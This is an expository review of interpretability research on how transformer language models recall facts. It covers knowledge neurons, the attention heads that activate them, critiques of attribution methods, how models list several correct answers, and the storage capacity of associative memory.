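Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied *next-token neurons* in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The output weights of such a neuron closely match the vector of one particular word. The team scored every neuron by its best match,

$$s_i = \max_t\; v_i\cdot e_t$$

where $v_i$ is the neuron value and $e_t$ the vector of token $t$. In GPT-2 Large, they selected the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers.

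They ran 10,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. They then trimmed each text from the beginning as far as they could while the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. For every head up to the neuron's layer, they computed the head attribution score $a_h\cdot k_i$ and counted the head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

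One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the word "number". One attention head activates it in texts about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it for identification numbers, such as "passport number". In GPT-2 Medium, one head activates a "day" neuron for hopes about the future ("it may one day"), and another activates it for "present-day" and "modern-day".

These examples are clearer than average. The team gave the language model GPT-4 texts in which a head was active or inactive and asked it to describe the difference. GPT-4 then used only its description to predict the head's activity on ten new texts. The mean score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing, and using 10 or 30 texts for the description instead of 20 did not improve it. The low score is partly due to GPT-4, which failed to recognise heads that respond to a phrase repeated from earlier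 in the text.

To test the heads' effects, Neo and colleagues set individual heads' outputs to zero. The probability of the neuron's word fell more on texts where the head was active than on those where it was inactive. The difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, but the drop was small compared with the original probability, perhaps because other heads have the same effect or compensate. Removing a head also removes its direct effect on the output and its effect on every other neuron, so the test doesn't show how much of the head's influence passes through the next-token neuron.

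The selection of cases also limits the result. The team examined only the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, and only heads active on 25% to 75% of those texts. This guarantees some dependence on context, so the study can't establish how common context-dependent heads are.

For the Curie problem, the main limitation is that the "number" neuron promotes the same word in both contexts.

### Which layers activate the relevant neurons

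Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, traced the activation of neurons that contribute to factual answers. They used 1,350 questions for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For a feed-forward neuron with coefficient $m$ and value $v$, they measured how much its output raises the log probability of the answer $w$:

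$$\log p(w\mid x+mv) - \log p(w\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and the model's output step converts each vector directly into probabilities. Setting the ten highest-scoring neurons for each question to zero cut the average probability of the answer from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large. Choosing the neurons by any of seven alternative scores reduced the probability less.

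To find what activates these neurons, the team computed the dot products between the keys of the top 100 neurons for each question and the outputs of earlier layers. In Llama-7B, the four most important layers for questions about countries were all attention layers, in the middle and later parts of the network. Feed-forward layers ranked first for colours and numbers in both models. An attention layer ranked first in seven of the twelve combinations of answer type and model.

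Attention is therefore a major source of activation, but earlier feed-forward layers also activate neurons in later ones. Their contributions can still depend on context, because an earlier layer may be responding to information that attention brought to the final token.

The attention outputs that matter for the answer depend in turn on feed-forward neurons in the shallow and middle layers. When Yu and Ananiadou chose 1,000 of these neurons for each question and set them to zero, the answer's probability fell by about 95% in both models. Setting 1,000 random neurons to zero lowered it by about 1%. This fits the account that early feed-forward layers add information to the subject's vector before attention extracts it.

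Many of the neurons that directly promote the answer seem to serve a whole category. In GPT-2 Large, an average of 27.6% of the top 300 neurons recurred in more than half of the questions with the same type of answer, compared with 14.1% in Llama-7B. One GPT-2 neuron promotes countries such as "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland". Switching it on would help the model answer with a country but do little to identify the right one.

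The dot products also measure only how strongly a layer pushes a neuron towards firing. The team did not block individual connections, so it is unclear how much each one changes the answer.

### Different neurons for the same fact

Questions about one fact can also activate different neurons when the wording changes. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, compared the knowledge neurons for paraphrases of the same question. The usual way to find such neurons is *integrated gradients*, which gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\bar m_i$ and adds up the changes in the answer's probability $P$:

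$$A_i = \bar m_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial m_i}(\alpha \bar m_i)\,d\alpha$$

If the calculation is exact and nothing else changes, a neuron's score equals $P(\bar m_i)-P(0)$, the amount by which the probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. A neuron counts as a knowledge neuron if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The data came from ParaRel, which provides several phrasings for each relation. After filtering, it contained 27,610 entries across 36 relations. The team tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B with integrated gradients and two variants of it. For each fact, they computed a consistency score:

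$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two paraphrases}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. All three methods agreed on this label for 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. In LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, but even the facts that passed the threshold averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

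Paraphrases can share neurons and still get a low score. Suppose eight paraphrases have five knowledge neurons each, of which two are common to all eight and three are unique to each paraphrase. The score is then $2/(2+24)=0.077$, which counts as inconsistent.

The 77% also depends on the cut-off. When an automatic method set it at about 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B, the figure fell to 70%. To address this concern, Chen and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.04 to 0.80 and found inconsistent facts at all of them. This supports the existence of such facts, but not any particular percentage. In this check, they also did not vary the attribution threshold, which determines how many neurons enter the calculation.

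Editing provided a further test. The team erased knowledge neurons by setting their weights to zero, then checked how often the model failed on paraphrases of the original question. The results for LLaMA3-8B were:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Failure on paraphrases | Unrelated answers preserved | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one phrasing | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
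| Inconsistent | Those for one phrasing | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all phrasings | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Those with consistently high scores | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing left 96% of answers to other phrasings correct, which supports the claim that different phrasings rely on different neurons. However, the model still answered the original phrasing correctly 66% of the time, so the erased neurons were often unnecessary even for the phrasing used to identify them.

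Redundancy could explain part of this. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes "degenerate" knowledge neurons, different neurons that can store the same fact. If one set is missing, another may supply the answer. The last row of the table also complicates the claim of separate neurons. Choosing neurons with high average scores and little variation across paraphrases raised the failure rate from 0.04 to 0.30 with limited side effects, which suggests that many "inconsistent" facts do rely on some of the same neurons across paraphrases.

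### Does attention select the neurons?

*Knowledge Localization* proposes *query localization* to account for the differences between phrasings. In this account, knowledge neurons belong to a question rather than to a fact, and attention selects the neurons for the current question. The paper tests the selection claim by weakening or strengthening the attention scores at the positions that received the most attention in each head.

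Weakening or strengthening attention changed the activations of the question's own knowledge neurons far more than those of random neurons or of the neurons linked to other paraphrases. It also changed the probability of the answer, and weakening attention had the larger effect. The researchers think that attention already selects the right neurons under normal conditions, so strengthening it helps little.

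The experiment shows that these neurons depend on attention, but not that attention selects which ones fire. Weakening attention to the most important words removes information about both the subject and the relation, so neurons that respond to those words should become less active. A stronger test would switch the attention pattern from one phrasing's to another's and check whether the second phrasing's neurons become active in place of the first's. In this experiment, the neurons for other paraphrases hardly changed.

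All the neuron sets in this study lead to the same answer, even if attention selects among them. Like the "number" neuron, they make it plausible that attention chooses among memories, but they don't show that it chooses among different facts about one subject.

### What knowledge neurons are evidence of

The same attribution method finds neurons for grammar, which has led some researchers to doubt that it identifies stored facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to the model BERT and found one neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can describe a singular noun and is only more common with plural ones.

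Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which partly reflect how often words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. This conclusion depends on how one defines knowledge. A neuron that links "Curie" with "Warsaw" only because the words often occur together could still help a model recall her birthplace.

The small effects they report are more damaging. Silencing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. They also point out that the standard procedure adjusts its thresholds until two to five neurons remain. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a product of the method.

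The same neurons can also have high attribution scores for unrelated facts. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) identified the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points, though it should have lowered it if those neurons stored the fact. Balogh found that these neurons tend to promote common function words, and argues that using attribution to locate facts confuses influence with storage.

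This result comes from one layer of a small model, and last-layer neurons may differ from those that add information about a name in earlier layers. It still shows a problem with adding up individual scores. The formula for integrated gradients implies that silencing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. If silencing 20 such neurons together raises it, either the neurons interact or the calculation used in practice differs from the formula.

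*Perturbation Probing* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of neuron rankings, which rely on each neuron's importance staying the same when others change. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to produce "Warsaw", removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, even though removing both would lose the answer. The assumption also fails when neurons partly cancel one another's output.

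In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed set of neurons per fact is too simple, but they object that earlier critics either did not explore the causes or gave up on neurons altogether. They defend neurons as the most natural unit and one that makes verification easier. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Capability Localization*, that researchers can localise a model's capabilities but not its individual facts.

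Chen's group later moved towards sparse autoencoder features. In a 2025 comparison of neurons and features, the group gave Gemma-2 models sets of 2,591 facts and varied the share that came from five chosen relations. Neurons linked to those relations were active even when none of the facts came from them, while the corresponding features responded much more specifically. A knowledge neuron's activity alone is therefore poor evidence that the model is using the fact attached to it.

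### The missing experiment

A direct test would hold the subject and a neuron's activation fixed, change only the context that attention supplies, and measure the answer. Neither Neo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this. Suitable prompts would be "Marie Curie's birthplace is" and "Marie Curie's profession is", which begin with the same name and end with the same word. The test could proceed as follows:

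1. Choose a neuron in a middle layer and record its activation at the final "is" in both prompts.
2. Fix the activation at a value $m$ that is normal for both prompts.
3. Keep the rest of the set-up the same, but insert the attention outputs from either the birthplace prompt or the profession prompt at the final position.
4. Measure $D$, the score of "Warsaw" minus the score of "physicist", and repeat with the neuron's activation set to zero.

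The neuron's effect in context $c$ is then

$$E(c) = D(m,c) - D(0,c)$$

If the neuron has a fixed effect on the prediction, $E$ should be about the same in both contexts, say 0.4. If later layers use its output differently depending on the relation, $E$ could be 0.4 in the birthplace context and −0.4 in the profession context. The same value would then support a different answer in each context, even though the neuron fires equally strongly in both. A neuron in the last layer couldn't show this pattern, apart from small effects of normalisation, because no later layer uses its output.

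A second version would test whether attention changes the answer by changing which neurons fire. Researchers would run the model normally, then repeat the run with the neurons that the context affects most held at their values from the other prompt. If the model no longer switches from "physicist" to "Warsaw", those neurons are necessary for the switch. If it still switches, attention may be copying the answer directly, or other neurons may be compensating.

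The causal mask prevents words after the name from affecting the computation at the name, so every neuron there has the same activation in both prompts. Researchers could silence a neuron at "Curie" and compare the damage to the two answers. Google DeepMind ran a similar test, but only on one athlete, Michael Jordan.

The main practical difficulty is that a single neuron may have too small an effect to measure, so the experiment would probably need to test groups of neurons and compare them with random groups of similar activity. It would also need many subjects. Activations would have to stay close to those that occur naturally, because combining one prompt's neurons with another's attention can put the model in a state it never normally enters.

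## When one question has several right answers

"Marie Curie's birthplace is" and "Marie Curie's profession is" share a subject but differ in their relation. "List three cities from China:" has a fixed subject and relation but several right answers. Once a model has written "1. Beijing 2.", it should continue with another Chinese city, such as Shanghai, rather than repeat Beijing. The list so far is the only context that changes from one answer to the next.

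### Two ways to continue a list

A model could look up a different answer each time if the key included the cities already listed. The feed-forward layer would then return only the next city. The lookup table could become very large. With ten cities, it could need 1,023 entries, one for each possible set of earlier answers that leaves at least one city to name. A model that always lists the cities in the same order would need only ten entries.

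Alternatively, the model could raise the scores of all the cities every time and lower those it has already named. The score of token $t$ would be

$$z_t = a_t - b\,g_t$$

where $a_t$ is the support from the subject and relation, $g_t$ is 1 if $t$ is already in the list and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou have 6, 5 and 4 points, and the penalty is 4. Beijing comes first. Its score then falls to 2, so Shanghai is next, and once Shanghai has fallen to 1, Guangzhou leads.

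This needs only addition, because the penalty for Beijing is the same for every question. That makes it easier than the problem with Ana and Ben.

### What happens inside two language models

Yan and Jia (2025) found in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* that trained models promote all the answers and then suppress the ones already given. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both with 32 layers, on requests for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only responses in which every answer was correct, cut each one off just before an answer, and examined how the model produced the next token.

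They used four methods:

- *Early decoding* converts the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer directly into token scores.
- Causal tracing estimates which layers and positions affect the answer.
- *Token Lens* applies early decoding to only the part of an attention layer's output that comes from chosen tokens. In the notation used for attention heads earlier, and leaving out normalisation, the score it gives token $t$ for a set of positions $T$ is $u_t\cdot\sum_h\sum_{k\in T}\alpha_{h,k}M_h x_k$.
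- Attention knockout, applied here at the last token, measures changes in the feed-forward layers. If a layer's output is $m$ in the normal run and $m'$ after the knockout, the difference $u_t\cdot(m-m')$ shows how much access to those tokens led the layer to raise or lower $t$.

After "List three cities from China: 1. Beijing 2.", the findings suggest the following sequence at the last token:

1. In the middle layers, attention brings in information about China. It mainly raises the score of "China" itself, and raises the cities less, most clearly around layer 25.
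2. From the middle layers onwards, feed-forward layers use this information to raise all three cities, including Beijing.
3. From about layer 27 or 28, attention to "Beijing" lowers Beijing's score, and the feed-forward layers lower it further. The score of "China" also falls, since the country isn't a valid answer.
4. In the last layers, attention from the final token to itself raises all three cities again, with Shanghai now ahead.

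Early decoding showed that the feed-forward layers supported all three answers at every step, even after the model had output some of them. If the model retrieved one new answer at a time, the later answers should have had little support at the first step.

In the knockout experiments, blocking attention to the subject reduced the feed-forward layers' support for the correct answers, even though the words "three cities" were still visible. This is stronger evidence that these layers use the subject than a positive score for Shanghai, which might only mean that a layer favours cities in general. Yan and Jia tracked the scores of the subject and the three answers. Also tracking a wrong city, such as Tokyo, would show how much of the lost support was specific to China.

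Causal tracing also showed that both the subject and the earlier answers matter. When the subject was corrupted, the important feed-forward outputs were in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token. When the earlier answers were corrupted, the important outputs were in early layers at those answers and in the final layers at the last token. In both cases, the largest effects on the next answer's probability were around 0.55.

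### Earlier answers also help with recall

Attention to "Beijing" prevents repetition, but when Yan and Jia blocked it, the feed-forward layers also gave less support to Shanghai and Guangzhou. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses earlier computation, because it had already promoted all three cities when it produced the first one.

This extra support could also offset a side effect of penalizing one city, which can lower the scores of similar words because their output directions overlap. Suppose the directions of the three cities have length one and a dot product of 0.4 with each other. Subtracting 4 units of Beijing's direction then takes 4 points from Beijing and 1.6 from each of the others. Shanghai falls from 5 points to 3.4, so an unrelated word with 3.5 would rank first. A small boost to the remaining cities would correct this, though the experiments don't test whether the boost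 serves this purpose.

Yan and Jia also asked whether separate attention heads handle recall and suppression. They counted a head as promoting a token if its score for the token was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, and as suppressing it if the score was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often promoted subject or answer tokens also tended to suppress such tokens often. This might mean that the same heads do both, but a head with large outputs would cross both thresholds more often whatever its function.

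### How much the experiments establish

These results are good evidence that feed-forward layers in a trained language model can support several answers at once, and that context can change which one comes first. They are weaker evidence that a single layer value contains all three answers. The main curves average over many prompts, so they could be positive for every answer position even if a layer raised only Beijing in one prompt and only Shanghai in another. The answers could also build up over several layers, with each layer contributing only some of them.

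Early decoding treats an intermediate output as if it went straight to the final readout, which Yan and Jia note may be unreliable, particularly in early layers. They also can't cleanly separate a feed-forward layer that retrieves "Shanghai" from its weights from one that amplifies a "Shanghai" signal already in the residual stream. The knockout doesn't resolve this, because it changes the input to every later layer at that position.

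Knockout can also understate how much the model depends on a token. It only stops the last token from attending directly to "China", but tokens in between may already carry information about the country. Other layers can also compensate. When Yan and Jia stopped the last token from attending to itself, the feed-forward layers gave all three answers more support, and the answer due next gained the most.

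The scores for multi-word answers cover only their first tokens, which is a particular problem for films. In one sample response, the first two Meryl Streep films are *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. Both titles start with "The", so a simple penalty on used tokens would also penalize the correct answer at the second step. Attention's direct support for answers was also much clearer for cities than for songs or films.

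Because the analysis includes only correct lists, it doesn't show whether repeated or invented answers come from weak suppression, poor recall or something else. Yan and Jia report the same overall mechanism across several prompt templates, which makes it less likely that a particular wording produced it.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) also found that models reorder candidates during factual recall. They traced information through models on three reasoning datasets and identified three phases. They call the second "Object Retrieval and Reranking". This fits the idea that retrieval produces candidates for later processing, but their tasks did not involve lists of several right answers.

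In the list, "Beijing" already appears in the text, so attention can find it and lower its score. Suppressing used answers can't explain how a model chooses between Curie's birthplace and her profession, because "physicist" doesn't appear in "Marie Curie was born in". The model must rule it out another way.

### When several answers can't lead together

The final readout limits which answers a model can favour at the same time. Each token's score is the dot product of the final vector $h$ with that token's output vector $w_t$, and the output vectors stay the same in every context. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) illustrates the problem with "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors roughly form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, then for every possible $h$

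$$h\cdot w_{\text{king}} + h\cdot w_{\text{woman}} = h\cdot w_{\text{queen}} + h\cdot w_{\text{man}}$$

"King" and "woman" therefore can't both score higher than both "queen" and "man", because the left side would then be larger than the right. The same contradiction rules out a linear memory for Ana and Ben. Chang and McCallum generalised this result in 2022 to other groups of words whose vectors lie in a small subspace.

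The limit matters less when the model lists answers one at a time, because each final vector has to rank only one right answer first, rather than every right answer above every wrong one. The model can rank "king" first at one step and "woman" first at the next, using a different final vector.

A model that can hold several items at one position may still be unable to retrieve the right one. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested this with facts stated in the prompt. In one case, Alice prepares food and consumes drinks, while Bob prepares drinks and consumes food. The wording encouraged models to represent both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" at the token "food". The test had 100 variations with four questions each, and each question was about one combination, such as what Alice prepares.

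The available open models failed, while some of the best closed models seemed to succeed. The four facts have the same crossed pattern as Ana and Ben's, so adding up support for "Alice" and "prepares" can't determine the answer. A model that can list Chinese cities may therefore still fail here. The comparison is indirect, because these models had to link facts they had just read, whereas Yan and Jia studied facts learned in training.

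### A memory that only has to rank answers near the top

If later layers reorder the candidates, a memory doesn't have to put the right answer first. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated how many more facts a single $d\times d$ matrix can store under this weaker requirement, which they call *listwise retrieval*. As in the earlier capacity results, the keys and answers are random vectors, and each of the $n$ keys has one correct answer out of $n$.

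Ranking first is expensive because the right answer must beat the strongest of all its competitors. In a simple sum of key-answer pairs, the right answer scores about 1, while the wrong answers' scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above zero. Setting it equal to 1 gives

$$d^2 = 2n\ln n$$

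This rough estimate matches the limit given earlier for a single matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues predicted that limit from a simplified problem in which each key has its own independent set of competing answers. Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original problem, where all keys share the same answers. The proof covers every possible matrix, so no storage rule can remove the factor $\ln n$.

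The test for listwise retrieval compares the right answer with the average of its $k$ strongest competitors. An answer that beats this average must also beat the weakest of the $k$, so it ranks among the top $k$. For example, if the competitors score 5, 3, 1 and 0 and $k$ is 2, the average is 4. A right answer that scores 4.5 passes and ranks second. One that scores 3.5 also ranks second but fails, so the test is stricter than necessary.

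If $k$ is a fixed share $r$ of all answers, the factor $\ln n$ disappears. The test can succeed for almost all keys as long as $n/d^2$ stays below

$$\alpha_c(r) = \frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-r)\big)}{r}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of its area to the left of $x$. $\kappa$ is the average strength, in standard deviations, of the strongest fraction $r$ of competitors. Simulations with $d = 400$ and $d = 600$ agreed closely with the formula.

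For $d = 1024$, the formulas give these approximate capacities:

| Right answer must be in | Facts stored | Weights per fact | Typical rank at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 48,600 | 22 | 1 |
| Top 0.1% | 85,000 | 12 | 32 |
| Top 1% | 129,000 | 8.1 | 500 |
| Top 15% | 309,000 | 3.4 | 18,500 |

The last column follows from an unusual feature of the trained memory, which at capacity places nearly all right answers at almost the same rank, just high enough to pass the test. In a simple sum of key-answer pairs, the ranks vary much more. With 309,000 facts, about a fifth of the sum's right answers would fall outside the top 15%.

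The advantage of using a list rather than requiring first place may be smaller than the table suggests. In simulations, moderately sized matrices stored more facts with the right answer ranked first than the large-matrix limit predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction, $d^2 \approx n(2\ln n - 3\ln\ln n)$, which would raise the first row to roughly 70,000 facts. The fixed-share theory also assumes that the list grows in proportion to the number of answers, so its figures are least certain for very short lists.

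A second component would have to do much of the selecting. Suppose one answer in a hundred is a city, and a relation-conditioned selector lets only cities through. In the 1% row, about five wrong cities would still rank above the right one. In the 0.1% row, an average of 0.3 wrong cities would rank above it, so the right city would usually come first.

Suppressing earlier answers would not remove those wrong cities, because they haven't appeared in the list. To name three Chinese cities correctly, a model must rank the right cities above the wrong ones before it excludes the ones it has already named. The theory also covers this case only by analogy, since it gives each key one right answer and a list request has several.
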